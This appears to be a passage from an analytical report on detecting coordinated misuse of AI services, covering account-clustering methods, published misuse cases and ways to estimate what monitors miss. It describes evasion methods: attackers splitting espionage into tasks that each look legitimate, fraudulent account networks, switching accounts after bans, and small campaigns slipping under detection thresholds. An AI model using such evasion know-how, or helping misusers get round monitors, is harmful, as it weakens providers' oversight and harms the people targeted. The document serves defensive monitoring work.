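The system matches two actions if different accounts perform them on the same target or from the same network address within a set time, such as an hour. It calculates the similarity of each pair of accounts by dividing the number of matched actions by the number of distinct actions the two performed between them. If each account follows 50 others and 40 of those actions match, the similarity is 40/60, or 0.67. The system then links pairs with high similarity and groups the linked accounts into clusters. Facebook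 acted only on clusters of more than 200 accounts, because its security staff had found that almost all the accounts in clusters of that size were malicious.

In August 2013, the system found 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram:

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Malicious accounts in a manually checked sample | Accounts that Facebook's other systems had missed |
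|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 76% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 89% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | no comparison |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | no comparison |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 98% |

The last column is strong evidence that comparing accounts can reveal misuse that other methods miss. The 99% figures show that the alarms were reliable, but not what share of campaigns escaped, which Cao and colleagues did not measure. The minimum size excluded every campaign with fewer than 200 accounts, so it would have excluded Khilar's planted campaigns of 50.

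After the first month, the number of accounts caught for page likes and Instagram follows fell, then stabilized at around 100,000 a week. Cao and colleagues suspect that attackers had run out of accounts or had paused to protect the ones they had left. A provider can't tell from the monitor's counts alone whether misuse has declined or has changed in a way the monitor no longer detects. Planting the same test campaigns every month would help by showing whether the monitor still catches them.

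SynchroTrap also had the advantage of comparing actions that match exactly, such as two accounts following the same person. An AI provider often lacks this advantage because two requests can serve the same task without sharing any words. The method is therefore best suited to bulk misuse with nearly identical prompts.

### Campaigns that AI companies have reported

AI companies have described many cases in which a large number of requests or accounts served one purpose. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a group that Anthropic believes is Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers fraud, other misuse, and distillation campaigns larger than those Anthropic reported in February. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) presents ten cases, including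 two networks OpenAI named Sneer Review and High Five, which wrote political comments in bulk. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a similar group of accounts that criticized US trade policy.

| Case | Scale | Shared trait | What the company disclosed about detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 (Anthropic) | About 30 targets | Sustained activity, with several operations per second at its peak | Only that the sustained activity triggered it |
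| Distillation by three laboratories, reported in February 2026 (Anthropic) | 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts | Payment methods, timing, network addresses and request metadata | Types of tool, without thresholds or error rates |
| Distillation by Alibaba, May to July 2026 (Anthropic) | 151 million exchanges, more than 3,500 accounts at the peak | A fixed prompt in each request | Types of tool, without thresholds or error rates |
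| Dating apps, April 2026 (Anthropic) | 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Accounts from the same resale networks | Only that general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts |
| Sneer Review, 2025 (OpenAI) | At least 220 comments | Comments that matched posts on TikTok and X | No method |
| High Five, 2025 (OpenAI) | Thousands of comments | Comments that matched posts on TikTok and Facebook, and ties to one marketing company | No method |
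| Tech and Tariffs, 2026 (OpenAI) | Not given | Language, hidden network locations and common themes | No method |

In the espionage case, the attackers claimed to be testing their clients' security and gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The company noticed the campaign because it went on for so long, but by then a handful of intrusions had succeeded. The report doesn't say how many accounts the attackers used or how many requests they made before the alarm. The monitor may have added up faint evidence, but it could also have reacted to the unusual speed or to a few suspicious requests.

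The distillation campaigns are clearer examples of misuse that shows up only in the aggregate. In February, Anthropic published a typical prompt, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Many honest users might send something similar. Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The evidence was the repetition, as it was for SynchroTrap, so we can learn little from the case about adding up faint suspicion scores.

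The February campaigns also varied in size. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. It attributed the campaigns partly from request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 per account. If each exchange had a d′ of 0.358, an account would send the 284 exchanges that the worked example requires in about eight hours. A campaign this large gives a monitor many exchanges to combine, so detecting it doesn't show that the monitor would detect a campaign a thousand times smaller.

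In other distillation campaigns, the requests were real work. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. Their requests could look entirely ordinary because the misuse was in what Moonshot did with the answers. Sun and colleagues proved that traffic alone may not be enough in a situation close to this one. Here the accounts provided the missing evidence, because Moonshot had used a network of 5,380 fraudulent ones.

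The requests from the dating apps also looked ordinary. The operator used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of a normal role-playing service, and Anthropic found that the deception was not visible in any single exchange. In a few sampled conversations, however, Claude did identify the harm in its reasoning.

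Many published cases also involved requests that were suspicious on their own, or evidence from outside the service. One biology investigation began when Anthropic's classifier blocked a single request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. Investigators then linked that request to other activity and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers hidden access to several companies' models.

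OpenAI's cases have similar origins, and none of them required a monitor that could add up hundreds of faint scores. Members of Sneer Review asked ChatGPT to write what looked like performance reviews of their own operation, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who had it edit work reports that revealed their security precautions. A scam network that OpenAI banned discussed detention, escape attempts and possible criminal liability. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), investigators connected accounts to Russian-speaking criminals through posts in a Telegram channel.

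The accounts are also one-sided. TechInformed reported in February 2026 that none of the three laboratories Anthropic had accused had responded publicly. Other companies have made related claims. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access limits to collect answers. Anthropic notes that Google published its own report on distillation in 2026. These reports support the claim that such campaigns are common, but they don't confirm Anthropic's figures.

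Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it has found. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but did not say how many it left out. The published cases may favour large, strange or careless campaigns because these make better reports. A provider also sees only the part of a campaign that uses its own models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that an operation may use different AI models at different stages.

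Real operators react to events, but a replayed campaign cannot. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Alibaba quickly moved to a second set of accounts after Anthropic banned the first, and the operator of the biology platform regained access within days. High Five tried to return several times, and OpenAI recognized it by technical and behavioural signs. A test with fixed campaigns can therefore overestimate how long a detection method will keep working.

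### Estimating what the monitor misses

Reviewing random accounts is an inefficient way to find missed misuse. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser, a review of 10,000 random accounts would find a misuser only about one time in ten.

A provider with two different monitors can use their overlap to roughly estimate how many campaigns both have missed. If one monitor finds 100 campaigns, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists, the first has found half of the second's campaigns. If it also finds half of all campaigns, there are about 200 in total, and the two monitors together have missed about 60. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones they catch again.

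The estimate assumes that the monitors make independent errors. If both catch conspicuous campaigns and miss careful ones, their detections will overlap more than those of independent monitors would, and the estimate of missed campaigns will be too low. In the extreme case where both find the same 80 campaigns, the formula gives a total of 80 and no misses, no matter how many campaigns they both missed.

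Known cases become more informative when the provider replays them in weakened form. It can take a campaign it has already caught, delete a random share of the requests and run the monitor again. An account in the February distillation campaigns had an average of 670 exchanges. If each exchange has a d′ of 0.358 and the account sends nothing else, the square-root rule predicts the following at a false-positive rate of one in a million:

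| Share of exchanges kept | Exchanges | d′ of the total | Predicted detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 670 | 9.3 | nearly 100% |
| Half | 335 | 6.6 | 96% |
| A quarter | about 168 | 4.6 | 45% |
| A tenth | 67 | 2.9 | 3% |

If the measured rates follow this curve, the monitor is accumulating evidence as predicted. If detection stays high when only a tenth of the exchanges remain, either each exchange carries more evidence than the provider assumed or a few conspicuous ones are responsible. The provider can find out which by removing the highest-scoring exchanges and repeating the test. The results will probably still overstate how well the monitor detects campaigns the provider has never seen, because a campaign it caught is likely to be easier to detect than one it missed.
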